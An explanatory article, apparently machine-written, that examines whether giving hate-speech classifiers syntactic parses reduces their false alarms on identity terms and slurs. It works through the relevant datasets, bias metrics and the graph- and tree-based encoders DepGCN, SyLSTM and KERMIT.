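# Does syntactic structure keep text classifiers from relying on slurs and identity terms?

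## How classifiers come to rely on single words, and what a parse adds

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed categories, such as spam or not spam, hateful or harmless. Most use machine learning. People label thousands of example texts by hand, and an algorithm fits a rule that reproduces those labels and applies to new texts. Hate speech detectors are classifiers of this kind. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) defines hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or aims to humiliate or insult its members.

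Toxicity classifiers often rely on single words. A slur raises the score even when members of the group use it among friends. An identity term, which names a social group without being an insult ("gay", "Muslim", "women"), may raise it too. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that early classifiers for Wikipedia comments gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. One remedy researchers have proposed since the 2010s is to give the classifier the sentence's grammatical structure, or syntax, along with its words. A classifier with information about who does what to whom should rely less on individual words, but researchers disagree about whether it does.

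### How the counts produce a shortcut

Counting words is enough to make a classifier rely on single words. Naive Bayes, one of the oldest text classifiers, is a bag-of-words model, which means it uses which words occur and how often, but not their order or relations. It treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. It starts with the odds that any post is toxic, then for each word in the post multiplies those odds by the ratio of the word's frequency in toxic training posts to its frequency in harmless ones.

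Suppose that 200 of 1,000 training posts are toxic, and that an identity term occurs in 40 of the toxic posts and 10 of the 800 harmless ones. The starting odds are 200 to 800, or 0.25. The term occurs in 20% of toxic posts (40/200) and 1.25% of harmless posts (10/800), so it is 16 times as common in the toxic ones. If every other word in a new post is neutral, meaning equally common in both classes, those words multiply the odds by 1 and drop out:

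odds of toxic = 0.25 × 16 = 4, so probability of toxic = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

The classifier flags the post. The probability would fall to one half only if the post's other words were, taken together, four times as common in harmless posts as in toxic ones. A five-word sentence about oneself rarely contains such words.

This is a lexical shortcut, a rule that ties a label to the presence of a word and fails when the word is used differently. In the training data, the rule is right for 40 posts out of 50. It fails on a forum where gay men talk about their lives, because most posts with the term there are harmless.

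Neural networks can in principle treat the same word differently in different contexts, but training favours the same rule. Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors on the labelled examples. Classifying every post that contains the term as toxic removes most of the error on those 50 posts before the network has made any use of context, and only ten posts count against the rule. Dixon and colleagues explained their own result this way. Their classifier was a convolutional network, which combines short runs of neighbouring words. It could capture context, but its training data had too few examples in which ignoring context caused an error.

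Their real data resemble the invented data. In 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the held-out test set, the word occurred in roughly 370 toxic comments and 270 harmless ones. Naive Bayes would then give an otherwise neutral comment containing "gay" a toxicity probability of about 0.58, six times the base rate. The skew does not affect all identity terms; "heterosexual" was, if anything, slightly rarer in toxic comments than overall.

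### Where the skew comes from, and four datasets

Some of the association between identity terms and toxic labels reflects how people write, since abusers do use "gay" as an insult. The way dataset makers collect hate speech adds to it. Harmful posts are rare, no more than 3% of tweets according to a survey by Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*. Annotators labelling a random sample would spend nearly all their time on harmless text, so dataset makers search for words they expect to find in abuse. The search shapes the toxic class and also keeps some kinds of harmless text out of the data. A search for slurs and angry hashtags will return few posts in which somebody mentions being gay while praising a film.

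Annotators can add to the problem. Davidson and colleagues suspected their annotators of skimming. The annotators seem to have labeled one tweet as hate speech because it contained a slur, though the tweet was attacking a sports team for having that slur as its name.

Experiments on syntax repeatedly use four collections of English tweets. Waseem and Hovy (2016) published the oldest with *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, and Davidson and colleagues published another a year later. *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) describes a larger one. The fourth, the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), was the basis of a 2019 competition in which 115 teams submitted results, as reported in *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019).

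| Dataset | Tweets | Sampling | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 16,914 | Twitter search for 17 terms over two months | 3,383 sexist, 1,972 racist, 11,559 neither |
| Davidson and colleagues | 24,802 | Random draw from tweets that contain a word on a hate speech list | about 5% hate speech, 76% offensive only, 17% neither |
| Founta and colleagues | 80,000 | 87.5% random; 12.5% picked for negative tone and an offensive word | abusive, hateful, spam, normal |
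| OLID | 14,100 (13,240 for training, 860 for testing) | Keyword search | 4,640 offensive, 9,460 not offensive |

Waseem and Hovy searched for tweets containing a racial slur, "immigrant", "islam terrorism" or "MKR", the hashtag of an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets. They wanted the data to include harmless uses of charged words, and it does include some, such as a tweet against banning Muslims. But "islam", "muslims" and "muslim" are the three most frequent words in the racist class, and Waseem and Hovy note that people need such words to discuss Islam at all. All the racist tweets also came from just nine accounts, about 219 tweets each, so a classifier could do well on that class by learning the habits of nine writers.

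Keyword sampling can also make words unrelated to abuse correlate with it in a dataset. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, cite a 2019 finding by Wiegand and colleagues that "football" and "commentator" were among the words most strongly correlated with the hateful category. Wiegand and colleagues attributed these correlations to narrow sampling.

Every tweet in the Davidson data contains a term from Hatebase, a lexicon that internet users compiled, so the presence of a listed word cannot separate the classes, but the specific word still can. Some homophobic and racist slurs appear mostly in tweets labeled hate speech, though a variant spelling of one of them appears in both hate speech and offensive tweets. Sexist slurs appear mostly in tweets labeled offensive.

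Founta and colleagues knew that word lists bias a sample and tried to limit that bias. They drew 70,000 tweets at random and added 10,000 that a sentiment program had rated strongly negative and that contained at least one word from two lists of offensive terms. They estimated that each kind of abuse makes up between 0.1% and 3% of tweets, so the random tweets would include at most about 2,100 of any one kind. The 10,000 tweets with listed words would therefore still have a large influence on what abuse looks like in the data.

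The OLID counts come from *Identifying and Categorizing Offensive Language in Social Media* (2021). Half of the tweets were collected with political keywords and half with non-political ones, because political talk contains more offensive language, according to *Offensive Language Detection on Social Media Using XLNet* (2025). OLID's annotators also marked whether an offence had a target and whether that target was an individual, a group or something else. These labels make OLID interesting for work on syntax, since the target of an insult often depends on grammar.

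### Measuring reliance on words

A false positive is a harmless text that a classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. A classifier has identity-term bias when this rate is higher for harmless texts that contain an identity term than for harmless texts in general.

An ordinary test set is a poor way to detect a classifier's reliance on single words. Test data usually come from the same collection as the training data and share its skew, so relying on those words works there too. Park and colleagues made this point about gender in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2018) and built a separate test set using a method from Dixon and colleagues.

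The method uses templates. Dixon and colleagues wrote short sentences with a gap, some harmless ("I am a ... person, ask me anything") and some toxic ("I hate all ..."), and filled the gap with about fifty identity terms. This gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Because the sentences differ only in the term, any difference in error rates between terms is the classifier's doing. The false positive equality difference adds these differences up:

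FPED = Σ |FPR − FPR(t)|, summed over all terms t

FPR is the false positive rate on the whole template set, and FPR(t) is the rate on sentences with term t. With three terms at 40%, 10% and 10% and an overall rate of 20%, FPED is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. A classifier with the same false positive rate on every term gets zero, even if that rate is high. The false negative equality difference is the same calculation using the false negative rate, the share of toxic sentences that the classifier misses.

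Both measures require a threshold, a score above which a text counts as flagged. Many websites instead use the raw scores to sort comments, so Dixon and colleagues adapted the AUC for them. The AUC is the probability that a random toxic text scores higher than a random harmless one. Computing it separately for each term hides bias between terms. In their made-up example, a classifier scores all sentences with "short" higher than sentences with "tall", toxic or not, yet the AUC is 0.93 within each group because toxic sentences still rank above harmless ones. To compute their pinned AUC, they mix texts containing the term with an equal number from the whole collection before ranking them. The pinned AUC is 0.84 for "tall" and 0.79 for "short", a gap that reveals the bias.

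Borkan and colleagues refined this in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). One of their measures checks whether a classifier scores harmless texts containing the term as less toxic than toxic texts without it, which is where a lexical shortcut causes errors. On that measure, an early version of Perspective, Google's commercial toxicity scorer, did badly on "homosexual", "gay" and "lesbian". A later version did better but still had the problem. They also assembled a test set of nearly two million real comments and annotated 450,000 of them for the identities mentioned.

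Functional tests are more specific. Röttger and colleagues introduced HateCheck in 2021 after interviewing people at non-governmental organisations. Its 29 tests cover seven target groups, and each checks one ability on short sentences whose label is beyond dispute. The harmless cases matter most for detecting reliance on single words: negated hate ("nobody should hate immigrants"), reclaimed slurs ("we are proud to be [slur]s") and neutral mentions of a group ("my neighbours are Muslims"). A classifier that relies on the slur or group name will pass the hateful tests and fail these. However, template sentences are short and plain, so a good result on them does not guarantee one on messy posts.

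Published comparisons of classifiers mostly give an F1 score instead. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags). A classifier can get a higher F1 by relying on an identity term. For example, on a test set with the same counts as the worked example, a classifier might flag all 50 posts with the identity term, 120 of the 160 other toxic posts, and 30 other harmless posts. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80, even though its false positive rate on harmless posts with the term is 100%. If a change to the classifier stops it from flagging the ten harmless posts with the term but makes it miss 20 of the 40 toxic ones, F1 falls to 0.76.

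Something similar happens in practice. Dixon and colleagues compared their original classifier with one trained on extra harmless text. On ordinary test comments, the two had nearly the same AUC (0.960 for the original and 0.959 for the other), but FPED fell from 74.13 to 52.94. These FPED totals exceed the number of terms, presumably because they add up ten training runs, so only their ratio is informative. In the Davidson experiment, the classifier had an overall F1 of 0.90 but a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.61 on the hate speech class. Its false positives included a tweet whose author, "as a gay man", welcomed an openly queer actor in a leading role.

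### The problem in recent classifiers

These examples are old for the field. Most classifiers now start from a pretrained transformer such as BERT, a large network that has already learned from a lot of text before it is adapted to hate speech, but they still have the same fault. In a study presented at the NAACL conference in 2025, Jin and colleagues filled each of 333 HateCheck templates with the same seven groups, which gave 2,331 sentences. They left out templates with slurs aimed at a particular group, since slurs differ in force. From each sentence's score they subtracted the median score for its template, to isolate the effect of the group's name.

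All five classifiers tested gave higher scores to sentences about gay people, black people and Muslims, and lower scores to sentences about women and disabled people. ToxDect-roberta, a detector that its makers trained specifically to reduce such bias, had the largest shift, 33.9 percentage points upwards for black people. The eight-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, did better than the one-billion-parameter version.

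The shift leads classifiers to flag harmless posts about some of these groups and miss real hate against others. On a set of more natural sentences written by a language model, Perspective caught 97% of the hateful posts about black people but only 55% of those about disabled people. Jin and colleagues also found that classifiers confuse hate with negative feeling in general. HateBERT, a BERT model further trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, correctly classified 91% of harmless posts with a positive emotion but only 32% of those with a negative one, which include posts objecting to hate. The larger Llama Guard classified 98% and 94% correctly, so at least this part of the problem is much smaller in a stronger model.

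Templates might exaggerate these effects. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) instead used 3,405 real examples of queer slang from film subtitles, Reddit and podcasts, covering more than 500 terms. Annotators had judged all of them harmless, so every flag is a false alarm. A light classifier used to filter training data for language models flagged 7.81%, and a version of HateBERT flagged 31.16%. Reclaimed slurs scored highest, but drag slang such as "throw shade" could score just as high. The two classifiers had different training data, so the comparison does not show that transformers are worse than simpler models. Volunteers from the community often, but not always, agreed with the main annotator on harmfulness, but such disagreement is unlikely to explain false alarms on nearly a third of the sentences. Veloso and colleagues tested only small models and note that larger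 ones may behave differently.

### What a parse contains

Davidson and colleagues did give their classifier some syntactic information. Besides words, its features included sequences of up to three parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun. The classifier still mislabeled the tweet about the actor. A part-of-speech sequence shows that an adjective comes before a noun, but not which verb the noun belongs to. A parse adds that information, and there are two kinds of parse.

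Take the sentence "Gay men deserve respect, not hate." A dependency parse links each word to the word it depends on and labels the link:

| Word | Depends on | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| gay | men | modifier |
| men | deserve | subject |
| deserve | (none) | root of the sentence |
| respect | deserve | object |
| not | hate | negation |
| hate | respect | second member of a pair |

A constituency parse groups the words into nested phrases instead, which brackets can show:

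[ [gay men] [deserve [ [respect], not [hate] ] ] ]

The phrase "gay men" is one unit, the subject. The rest is a verb phrase, which contains another unit, "respect, not hate".

Swapping "respect" and "hate" makes the sentence hateful. Both versions contain the same six words once each, so a bag-of-words model such as naive Bayes must give them the same score. In the parse, however, "hate" moves from the negated position to the object position. A classifier with access to the links could learn to distinguish sentences where "hate" is the thing deserved, while a bag-of-words classifier can only learn that "gay" and "hate" occur together.

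Word order alone would also tell these two sentences apart, and neural networks that read words in sequence have access to that order. A parse is more useful than word order when related words are far apart. In "Gay men, whatever the trolls on this site write, deserve respect", seven words separate "men" from "deserve", but the dependency parse links them directly.

A parse contains no judgement about the words. "Gay men deserve respect" and "Gay men deserve contempt" have the same tree, of either kind. A classifier therefore needs the words as well as the structure, and "gay" still has the same lopsided counts in the training data.

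## The case that structure helps, and how the encoders work

Supporters of the syntactic remedy accept that the word counts are lopsided. Their answer is that a classifier can count relations instead of words, and that relations may have quite different counts. Take the invented data again, in which an identity term occurs in 40 of 200 toxic posts and 10 of 800 harmless ones. Suppose that in 35 of the 40 toxic posts the term is the target of an attack, for example as the object of "hate", and that this never happens in the harmless posts. Now give naive Bayes two features in place of the word: "term as target" and "term in another role". A harmless sentence about oneself has only the feature "term in another role", which occurs in 5 toxic posts (2.5%) and 10 harmless ones (1.25%), so it is twice as common in toxic posts:

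odds of toxic = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so probability of toxic = 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.33

The same classifier, with the same posts and labels, gave 0.8 when its feature was the plain word. The improvement depends on removing the plain word, though. A classifier that has both the word and the relation can still put most of its weight on the word, and every system described below keeps the words in some form.

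### Hate as a relation

Burnap and Williams (2015), in *Cyber Hate Speech on Twitter*, came to this view by reading tweets. They collected 450,000 tweets from the two weeks after Islamist extremists murdered the soldier Lee Rigby in London in May 2013, and paid crowdworkers to label 2,000 of them. Many of the hateful tweets contained slurs, but others contained calls such as "send them home" and "get them out", in which no single word is hateful. These phrases set a group, "them", apart from "us", which sociologists call othering. Part-of-speech patterns would not pick out these phrases, because "get them out" is a verb, a pronoun and an adverb, and the harmless tweets were full of phrases with a similar pattern, such as "leave them alone".

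In *Us and them* (2016), Burnap and Williams extended the argument from religion to race, sexual orientation and disability. They also explained why n-grams, which are runs of two to five neighbouring words treated as one feature, are a poor substitute for syntax. N-grams capture some context, but if two related words are near opposite ends of a sentence, no n-gram contains both.

Burnap and Williams focused mostly on hate that a word-based classifier misses. Goel and Sharma (2022), in *Leveraging Dependency Grammar for Fine-Grained Offensive Language Detection using Graph Convolutional Networks*, applied the same reasoning to false alarms, and their opening example is "I am a gay man". They wrote that syntactic features "prevent over-generalization on specific word classes", such as profanities and racial terms, because these features depend on how the words are arranged. One pattern they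 cite from earlier work is "I" followed by an intensifier, a verb of feeling and a group, as in "I really hate [group]". Changing "hate" to "admire" removes the attack while keeping the group's name.

Narang and Brew (2020), in *Abusive Language Detection using Syntactic Dependency Graphs*, stated the idea most precisely. They treated abuse detection as a case of relation extraction, the task of determining from a text whether two things have a given relation, such as employee and employer. For abuse, the relation is "attack", between the speaker and a protected group. They took their definition of abuse from *Hate Lingo* (2018), by ElSherief and colleagues, which criticised earlier work for ignoring the target of hate speech. On this view, a group's name is evidence of abuse only if the sentence attacks that group. Narang and Brew described their model as "insensitive to the cues from unrelated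 single words", so they expected it to do well on future datasets with better sampling and labels.

If they are right, syntax deals with the cause of identity-term bias. The same word occurs in both hateful and harmless relations, so a classifier that judges by the relation doesn't need the skewed word counts. It would also keep working on a forum where the word is common and attacks are rare. After testing their model on several types of hate, Alorainy, Burnap and colleagues (2018) made the related claim in *'The Enemy Among Us'* that othering language helps a classifier generalise.

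Mastromattei and colleagues (2022), in *Syntax and prejudice*, put forward the boldest version as a hypothesis: structural features are "naturally ethically-unbiased". A noun phrase followed by a verb phrase belongs to no ethnic group. (Their own tests went against the hypothesis.)

A parse also directly links related words that are far apart, a practical advantage noted in the previous section. Marcheggiani and Titov (2017), in *Encoding Sentences with Graph Convolutional Networks for Semantic Role Labeling*, studied how to identify who did what to whom in a sentence. In their English data, 20% of the participants in an action were more than five words away from the word for the action. If a model could jump along just one dependency link, the longest on the path between them, the share fell to 9%. In their Chinese data, it fell from 30% to 13%. Tweets are short, so long distances are probably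 rarer in them.

A large pretrained network may learn such links without a parser. Narang and Brew mention a 2019 finding by Clark and colleagues that some components of BERT track grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its object. But Narang and Brew wanted to filter posts as they arrive, and BERT was too slow for that. A parser gives a small network links that it would otherwise need a great deal of text to learn.

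How much of the relation reaches the classifier depends on the encoder, the part of the system that turns the parse into numbers.

### Typed dependencies as features

The simplest method makes a list of the links in the dependency parse and treats each link as a feature, just as a bag-of-words model treats each word. Burnap and Williams used a parser from Stanford University, which writes a link as a relation label followed by two words, the governing word first. Their example, "Send them all back home", gives five links:

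| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| root(ROOT-0, Send-1) | "send" is the root of the sentence |
| nsubj(home-5, them-2) | "them" is the subject of "home" |
| det(home-5, all-3) | "all" is the determiner of "home" |
| amod(home-5, back-4) | "back" is an adjective that modifies "home" |
| xcomp(Send-1, home-5) | "home" completes the meaning of "send" |

The numbers are positions in the sentence. Burnap and Williams saw the othering in the link between "them" and "home". If the parser handles "leave them alone" the same way, it links "them" with "alone" instead, so the two phrases have different features even though their parts of speech are much the same.

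The parse is poor, since "all" belongs with "them" and "back" is not an adjective here. Burnap and Williams interpreted the link between "all" and "home" as a sign that the whole group should go home. The sentence does mean that, but the link doesn't represent it. This may not matter much for the classifier. As long as the parser makes the same mistake every time, the phrase always produces the same features, and the classifier can learn what they predict.

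The 2016 system converts the links to lower case, forms runs of one to three links in the order of the parser's list, and keeps 2,000 of these runs. It can then add 2,000 word n-grams and a list of known hateful terms. The classifier is a linear support vector machine, which learns a weight for each feature and adds up the weights of the features present in a tweet. A link can therefore correct for a word only by outweighing it. If a group's name has a weight of +2, a harmless link that contains the name needs a weight below −2 to bring the sum under zero. In 2015 Burnap and Williams had also tried keeping only the links most typical of hate, which they identified using a tenth of the labelled tweets.

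Of the four methods, this one keeps the most detail about each link: the label, the direction and both words. But apart from the short runs, it doesn't record how the links connect to form a tree. It also has trouble with new wordings, since a weight learned for "burn" with the object "Korans" doesn't apply to "torch" with the same object. Zhang, Qi and Manning (2018), in *Graph Convolution over Pruned Dependency Trees Improves Relation Extraction*, criticised feature-based models on these grounds. The position numbers could make this problem worse. Burnap and Williams list features such as dobj(burn-6, korans-9), and if their classifier used them in that form, the same verb and object two words later in a tweet would count as a different feature.

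A link also does not always express an attack. The 2015 list of links typical of hate includes amod(people-7, black-6), which is the phrase "black people". A classifier that gives weight to that link is using a lexical shortcut that covers two words.

### DepGCN: a graph over the parse

Narang and Brew's model, DepGCN, replaces the list of links with a graph convolutional network (GCN). It starts with a vector (a list of numbers) for each word, which combines a pretrained word vector, the word's part of speech and a tag for names of people, places and the like. Words of similar meaning have similar pretrained vectors, so "burn" and "torch" start with some similar numbers, which helps the model handle new wordings.

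The parse enters as an adjacency matrix A, a table with one row and one column for every word. The entry A(i,j) is 1 if a dependency links words i and j, and 0 otherwise. Narang and Brew make two changes to the parser's tree. They ignore the direction of each link, so A(i,j) always equals A(j,i), and they link every word to itself. Each layer of the network then computes a new vector for each word:

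new h(i) = ReLU( Σ A(i,j) · W h(j) / d(i) + b ), summed over all words j

Here h(j) is the current vector of word j, and d(i) is the number of links word i has, including the link to itself. Each layer has its own learned weights, the matrix W and the vector b. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Zhang and colleagues, whose relation extractor Narang and Brew adapted, explain the self-links and the division by d(i). The self-links keep a word's own vector in its update, and the division prevents words with many links from getting much larger vectors than the rest regardless of meaning.

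If W leaves the vectors unchanged, b is zero and ReLU is left out, the formula makes each word's new vector the mean of its own vector and those of its neighbours in the tree.

Narang and Brew's example is a hateful tweet, "[group] are essentially just mentally ill gay people", with the group's name removed. The target is the first word and the attack word, "ill", is the sixth, so they are five words apart. The tree looks like this, with the less important words attached in the usual way:

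| Word | Neighbours in the tree |
|---|---|
| people | [group], are, essentially, ill, gay |
| ill | people, mentally, just |
| [group], are, essentially, gay | people |
| mentally, just | ill |

The word "ill" is one step from "people", which is one step from the group's name. In the simplified version, the first layer makes the vector of "people" an average of six words, including "ill" and the group's name, so a sixth of it comes from each. The group's own vector becomes half itself and half "people", with nothing from "ill" yet. In the second layer, it takes in half of the new "people" vector, a sixth of which is "ill", so "ill" makes up a twelfth of the result. Each added layer lets a vector draw on words one step further away. Narang and Brew used two layers and found that more brought no improvement, perhaps because the trees of short texts are shallow. A convolutional network that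 reads the words in order would need a window of at least six words to cover both the target and the attack.

DepGCN then combines the word vectors into one vector for the sentence. It excludes the leaves of the tree, which are words linked to only one other word, because the layers barely change them. (The printed formula has an equals sign that would select only the leaves, but the text makes clear that they should be excluded.) It then takes the largest value in each position across the remaining vectors (max pooling). A few ordinary layers turn the result into a score for each class.

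In the example, only the vectors for "people" and "ill" remain. The group's name is a leaf, so its own vector disappears, but the name still makes up a ninth of the final "people" vector and a twenty-fourth of the "ill" vector. Both vectors therefore mix the attack with its target, as they must for the argument from relations to hold.

In "I am a gay man", by contrast, every other word attaches to "man", so "man" is the only word that is not a leaf, and its vector represents the whole sentence. After two layers of plain averaging, that vector is 44% "man" and 14% each of "I", "am", "a" and "gay", whereas a simple average of the five words would be 20% "gay". The model therefore dilutes the identity term but does not remove it, which partly supports Narang and Brew's claim. A trained network also has learned weights, which can amplify the 14% share if that reduces errors on the training data.

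DepGCN keeps the shape of the tree but discards the labels and direction of the links. In both "racists hate immigrants" and "immigrants hate racists", "hate" is linked to each of the two nouns, and the nouns have the same part of speech. The basic DepGCN therefore computes exactly the same score for both sentences, even though the argument from relations depends on distinguishing who attacks whom. DepGCN can distinguish many other pairs. "Gay men deserve respect, not hate" and its hateful counterpart from the previous section have different graphs because "not" attaches to a different word. Zhang and colleagues make the same point with "A's son, B" and "B's son, A", where the possessive ending attaches to a different name.

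A GCN does not have to give up this information. Marcheggiani and Titov had already designed one that keeps it:

new h(v) = ReLU( Σ g(u,v) · ( V h(u) + b ) ), summed over v and its neighbours u

The network uses one matrix V for links followed from the governing word to the dependent word, another for the opposite direction and a third for self-links. The vector b depends on the label, so a subject link has a different effect from an object link. The network also computes a gate g(u,v) between 0 and 1 for each link, which lets it give less weight to links that the parser probably got wrong. Marcheggiani and Titov didn't use a separate matrix for every label because English would have required 97 matrices per layer, too many to train on their data.

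Zhang and colleagues tried both direction and labels but dropped them because direction did not help and gates that depended on the labels made their model worse. They attributed the worse results to overfitting, where a model learns chance patterns in its training examples. Narang and Brew found that direction made their model worse. Their datasets were small, with only 1,430 hate speech tweets in the Davidson data, so the simpler graph was a reasonable choice. However, it gives the model less information about the relation than the theory requires.

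DepGCN lacks a safeguard found in the relation extraction model it was adapted from. Zhang and colleagues' model is given the two entities whose relation it must classify. It replaces both with placeholders for their type, such as "person", so it cannot rely on their names, and it computes a separate vector for each. Narang and Brew could not do this because tweets often have no explicit subject and object, or have ones that the parser misses, so the group's name stays in DepGCN's input.

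DepGCN uses the whole tree, so a negation can still affect the word it negates. This makes it safer in one respect than some older relation extractors, which kept only the words on the shortest path between two names. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a sentence states that "he" was not a relative of Mike Cane, but the path leaves out "not".

Narang and Brew built a second version to cope with misspelt words and faulty parses. A BiLSTM, a network that reads the sentence in both directions, first adjusts each word's vector to its context, and the GCN then works on the adjusted vectors. This version can distinguish "racists hate immigrants" from "immigrants hate racists" because the BiLSTM's vectors depend on word order, but the parse contributes nothing to this distinction.

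### SyLSTM: word order first, then the parse

Goel and Sharma's model, SyLSTM, always includes a BiLSTM. The system first cleans up the tweet, for instance by splitting hashtags into words and turning emoji into text, and looks up a vector for each word. The BiLSTM, which has two layers, then produces a vector for each word in its context and final states that summarise the whole sentence.

The word vectors go to a GCN, along with a parse from the software package spaCy. Goel and Sharma add a reverse link for every dependency and a self-link for every word, which gives the same kind of undirected graph as in DepGCN. The update formula comes from *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016), by Kipf and Welling:

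new H = ReLU( D^(−1/2) · Ã · D^(−1/2) · H · W )

H contains the vectors of all the words, Ã is the adjacency matrix with self-links, and D contains the number of links of each word. The two D terms divide the contribution of word j to word i by the square root of d(i) × d(j), whereas DepGCN divides it by d(i) alone. Narang and Brew print the two versions as if they were equal, but they are not. The difference matters for words with few links. In the tree used above for "I am a gay man", "man" has five links and "gay" has two, counting self-links, so "gay" enters the vector of "man" with a weight of 1/√10, or about 0.32, instead of DepGCN's 0.2. Kipf and Welling's formula thus gives more weight to an adjective that has no dependents, and identity terms are often such adjectives.

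Another layer condenses the GCN's output. SyLSTM then joins the result to the BiLSTM's final states, which bypass the GCN through a residual link. A last layer computes the class probabilities from both.

Goel and Sharma gave up the labels because one label can cover very different meanings. For example, "computational" and "designed" may both be labeled adjectival modifiers of "techniques", though they describe the techniques in different ways. In their view, the BiLSTM's vectors already contain what matters about a relation, and the graph only needs to show which words belong together. Leaving out the labels also helps on Twitter, where parsers make many mistakes, because SyLSTM's graph stays the same if the parser calls an object a subject but attaches it to the right verb. Attaching the word to the wrong verb still makes the graph wrong, and adding labels would not fix that.

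The model has about 9.5 million trainable weights, compared with 110 million in BERT. Like DepGCN, it keeps the tree's shape but discards labels and direction, though the BiLSTM makes up for some of that loss by encoding word order. The residual link is harder to reconcile with the claim that syntax prevents over-generalisation, because it carries the BiLSTM's final states, which are computed without the parse. If the BiLSTM has learned to associate "gay" with toxicity, that association can reach the last layer directly, and nothing in the architecture makes that layer give more weight to the GCN's output.

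### KERMIT and KERM-HATE: the whole tree as one vector

KERMIT is the only one of these encoders that uses a constituency parse. Zanzotto, Santilli and colleagues (2020) built it for text classification in general. They accepted that pretrained transformers such as BERT learn some syntax. But it is hard to tell what syntax these models have learned or how they use it, so the researchers added the parse tree in a form that people can inspect.

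The idea goes back to tree kernels, which measure how similar two trees are by counting the fragments they share. A fragment is a piece of the tree in which each node has either all of its children or none. A simple tree for "gay men deserve respect" has 59 fragments, including small ones, such as the adjective node with "gay" below it, and large ones, such as the whole sentence with the last word missing. "Gay men deserve contempt" also has 59 fragments, and 45 of them are the same. A classifier can only tell the two sentences apart by the 14 fragments in each that contain the last word.

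Listing every possible fragment would take an enormous vector. Zanzotto and Dell'Arciprete (2012), in *Distributed Tree Kernels*, found a way to pack them into a small one, and KERMIT follows their method:

1. Every node label, such as "noun phrase", and every word gets a fixed vector of 4,000 random numbers. Long random vectors are almost perpendicular to one another. Scaled to a length of about 1, two different ones have a dot product (the sum of the products of their matching entries) that is typically within 0.02 of zero, while a vector's product with itself is about 1. The labels are therefore easy to tell apart, and no training is necessary.
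2. To represent a fragment, KERMIT combines the vectors of its nodes. It uses circular convolution, which multiplies the entries of two vectors in all pairings and adds up the products in a fixed rotating pattern. The vectors (1, 0, 2) and (3, 1, 0), for example, give (5, 1, 6). The result is as long as the originals but resembles neither of them. Plain circular convolution gives the same result in either order, so KERMIT first shuffles the entries of one vector according to a fixed rule. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" then get different vectors.
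3. KERMIT adds up the vectors of all the fragments, with less weight on larger ones. A fragment with k nodes has the weight 0.4^(k/2). A recursive formula computes the sum in one pass through the tree, without listing the fragments.

The sum is a single vector of 4,000 numbers for the sentence. The dot product of two such vectors is approximately the weighted number of fragments the sentences share, so the small vector can replace the enormous one with nearly the same result. KERMIT joins the sentence vector, in some versions after a few trainable layers, to BERT's summary vector for the text, and a final layer predicts the class.

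KERM-HATE, the hate speech detector of Mastromattei and colleagues, has the same two inputs, a KERMIT vector and the output of the smaller standard version of BERT. It adds four layers, alternating in size between 2,000 and 4,000 numbers, that process the combined vector before the final decision. Because each tree fragment has a known vector, the system can trace a decision back to the tree and colour each node by how much it contributed. A person can use this "heat parse tree" to check whether the classifier relied on a syntactic construction or on a group's name.

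KERMIT keeps phrase types, their nesting and word order. It doesn't label subjects and objects, but the tree often implies them, since in a simple English sentence the subject is the noun phrase next to the verb phrase and the object is inside the verb phrase. The encoding loses some detail because so many fragments share 4,000 numbers, and the weights reduce the influence of large fragments.

These weights are a problem for the idea that structural features are naturally unbiased, because the words are part of the tree. Of the 59 fragments of "gay men deserve respect", 17 contain "gay" and only 18 contain no words. The fragment containing just "gay" and its adjective node has a weight of 0.4, while the 12-node tree of the whole sentence has a weight of about 0.004. The identity term with its part of speech therefore counts about a hundred times as much in KERMIT's vector as the whole tree.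 The BERT half of the system also receives the word, without any tree.

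## The case that structure does not remove the shortcut

There are three independent arguments against using syntax to remove the shortcut. The first is that all the encoders add structure to the words without removing them. KERMIT's vector, for example, gives a large weight to the fragment that contains only "gay" and its part of speech, and the other encoders have a similar weakness. The second is that large pretrained networks already represent much of a sentence's grammar, so a parser adds little to them. The third is that skewed samples and labels would mislead any encoder trained on the same tweets.

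### The words are still in the input

As Narang and Brew point out, each DepGCN layer is a plain average over a word and its neighbours if W leaves the vectors unchanged, b is zero and there is no ReLU. In the tree for "I am a gay man", "man" has five links, counting its self-link, so one layer gives:

man after one layer = (I + am + a + gay + man) / 5

Each word here stands for its starting vector. DepGCN pools only over "man" in this example, so this vector represents the whole sentence, and "gay" has a weight of 0.2 in it. A model that averaged the words without a parse would produce the same vector.

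In the second layer, "gay" reaches "man" by two routes. A fifth of the vector for "man" now comes from "gay", and so does half of the vector for "gay" itself. The other three words contain only themselves and "man", so they contribute nothing:

weight of "gay" after two layers = (1/5 + 1/2) / 5 = 0.14

More layers don't wash the term out. Its weight rises to 0.158 after the third layer and settles at 2/13, or about 0.154.

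Training can easily undo the drop from 0.2 to 0.14. If the last step of the classifier is linear, replacing "gay" with "tall" changes the score by 0.14 times a fixed difference between the two words. Making the weights in that step 1.43 times as large restores the effect the word had at 0.2.

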